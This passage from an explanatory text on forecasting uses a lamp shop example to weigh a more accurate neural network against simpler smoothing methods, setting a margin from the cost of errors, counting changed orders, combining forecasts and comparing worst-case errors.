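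*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) calls the threshold of one standard error a convention, like the 5% level in significance tests, and notes that a one-sided test at that level would correspond to about 1.6 standard errors. In the lamp shop, a measured gap of 0.02 exceeds one standard error after 64 independent origins and 1.6 standard errors after 164. Between 64 and 164 origins, the first threshold therefore selects the more accurate method and the second selects the simpler one.

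### A margin set from the cost of errors

After 400 forecast origins, the owner knows that the network is probably more accurate. The owner must still work out how much money the 0.02 difference is worth, because the standard error doesn't measure that.

To convert MASE into lamps, the owner multiplies it by the naive method's average error in the fitting period, say 15 lamps. A gap of 0.02 is then 0.3 lamps a month. If each lamp of error costs £4 on average, through lost profit when lamps run out or storage and discounts when they don't sell, the network saves £1.20 a month, or £14.40 a year. The margin at which the network just pays for itself is

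margin = extra yearly cost ÷ (number of series × forecasts per year × naive error × cost per lamp of error)

The next table applies this to three businesses. The single shop would pay a consultant £600 a year to look after the network. A chain would pay £30,000 for one system that covers all its series.

| Business | Monthly series | Extra yearly cost | Margin | Yearly value of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
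| One shop, one type of lamp | 1 | £600 | 0.83 | £14 |
| 1,000 shops, one type | 1,000 | £30,000 | 0.042 | £14,400 |
| 1,000 shops, five types | 5,000 | £30,000 | 0.008 | £72,000 |

The single shop should use smoothing even if the gap of 0.02 is certain, because the network would need a MASE of about 0.12 to cover its cost. The chain with one type of lamp should also use smoothing. The chain with five types should use the network if it trusts the measurement, since the gain is worth more than twice the cost.

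The larger chain can trust the measurement more if the test is longer. With 400 independent origins, the adjusted estimate of 0.017 is worth about £62,000 a year. With 40, the estimate of 0.008 is worth about £28,000, slightly less than the network costs. The one-standard-error rule would choose smoothing in that case. But the gap is very uncertain and a lot of money depends on it, so the chain would do better to collect more evidence, which it can do quickly with 5,000 series.

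The £4 is the least reliable number in the calculation. A lost sale and an unsold lamp rarely cost the same, and few owners know either figure precisely. But the costs don't have to be exact if one method is better across the whole plausible range. Holte and a colleague devised cost curves to check this in classification. A cost curve plots a method's expected cost against a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the costs of the two kinds of mistake with how common the two classes are. On data about credit applications in Japan, a one-level tree had a lower expected cost than a much larger tree above about 0.45 and a higher one below it. A lender choosing between them would therefore need to know only whether its own value was above or below 0.45.

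The lamp shop's owner can do something similar by recalculating the saving, first assuming that a lost sale costs twice as much as an unsold lamp, and then four times as much. If the saving is less than the cost of the network in both cases, the exact ratio doesn't matter.

### Counting changed decisions

The owner can also compare the two methods without an error measure, by turning their past forecasts into orders and looking only at the months in which the orders differ.

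The two methods might lead to different orders at nine of the 40 monthly origins, by one box each time. If the network's order were better in five of those months and smoothing's in four, and each worse order cost an extra £48 (12 lamps at £4 each), the network would save £48 over the 40 months. This is £14.40 a year, the same as in the calculation from MASE.

A count of five months against four makes it easy to see how little evidence there is, even for a manager who would struggle to interpret a gap of 0.02. If one of the nine months had gone the other way, smoothing would have come out ahead by £48.

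Counting changed decisions only works if the business has a fixed way of turning forecasts into decisions. The count can also mislead if nobody estimates what each change costs, since one order that leaves a shop out of stock in December may matter more than eight small surpluses. A national weather service can't use this method directly because it doesn't know most of the decisions people make with its forecasts.

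### When a huge model is the easier one to run

The rule assumes that the owner can rank the methods by simplicity, and pre-trained models make that difficult. TimesFM-3, for example, has far more parameters than AutoARIMA but ran much faster. If a similar model were licensed for business use and matched the accuracy of a carefully tuned ARIMA model, the owner would find it hard to decide which of the two was simpler.

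The pre-trained model is simpler to maintain, but ARIMA's forecasts are simpler to explain when an auditor wants to know why one was 20% too high. A shop that makes its own ordering decisions will usually care more about upkeep, while a bank that has to defend its forecasts will usually care more about explanation.

The first premise doesn't favor either model, since they are equally accurate. Hand's argument is also harder to apply than usual, because the pre-trained model hasn't learned the fine details of this shop's sales but may rely on patterns from other series that don't hold here. Using it also makes the business depend on a supplier, who may change or withdraw it. The owner should first check whether the seasonal naive method also falls within the margin, because it is easier to run than either model and anyone can explain it.

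### Combining instead of choosing

The owner could also average the forecasts from smoothing and the network. If both are unbiased and their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the average would have a MASE of about 0.916, lower than either method alone. But the shop would still have to pay for the network. The average belongs on the list of candidates as the most complex of the three methods, and the owner should ask whether a MASE 0.034 lower than that of smoothing is worth the cost.

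Combining simple methods is often more attractive. If the owner averages smoothing with another simple method that also scores 0.95, and their errors again have a correlation of 0.9, the average scores about 0.926, slightly better than the network, for almost no extra effort. With a correlation of 0.98, the average would score only about 0.945.

Gayler suggests that lenders combine models differently, by fitting a linear model first and then fitting a tree to the errors that remain. The linear model does most of the predicting, which limits the damage if the fine details captured by the tree change. If the tree stops helping, the lender can remove it and keep the linear model.

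### Equal on average, better in the worst case

Finally, a complex method may have the same average error as a simple one but avoid the simple method's worst failures. The rule seems to favour the simple method, since the averages match. Whether that is right depends on how the harm from an error grows with its size.

Suppose a simple method misses by 5 lamps in nine months out of ten and by 55 in the tenth, while a complex one misses by 10 every month. Both have an average error of 10 lamps. If every lamp of error costs £4, the two methods cost the same and the owner should use the simple one. If costs rise with the square of the error, because a large shortage drives customers away for good, the simple method costs more than three times as much, since its mean squared error is 325 and the complex method's is 100.

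In that case the owner was applying the rule to the wrong measure, because the methods did not match on the one that matters to the shop. If a single failure could ruin the business, even squared error may understate the harm. The owner can then set a maximum acceptable error, discard every method that exceeds it in realistic tests, and choose the simplest adequate method that remains.
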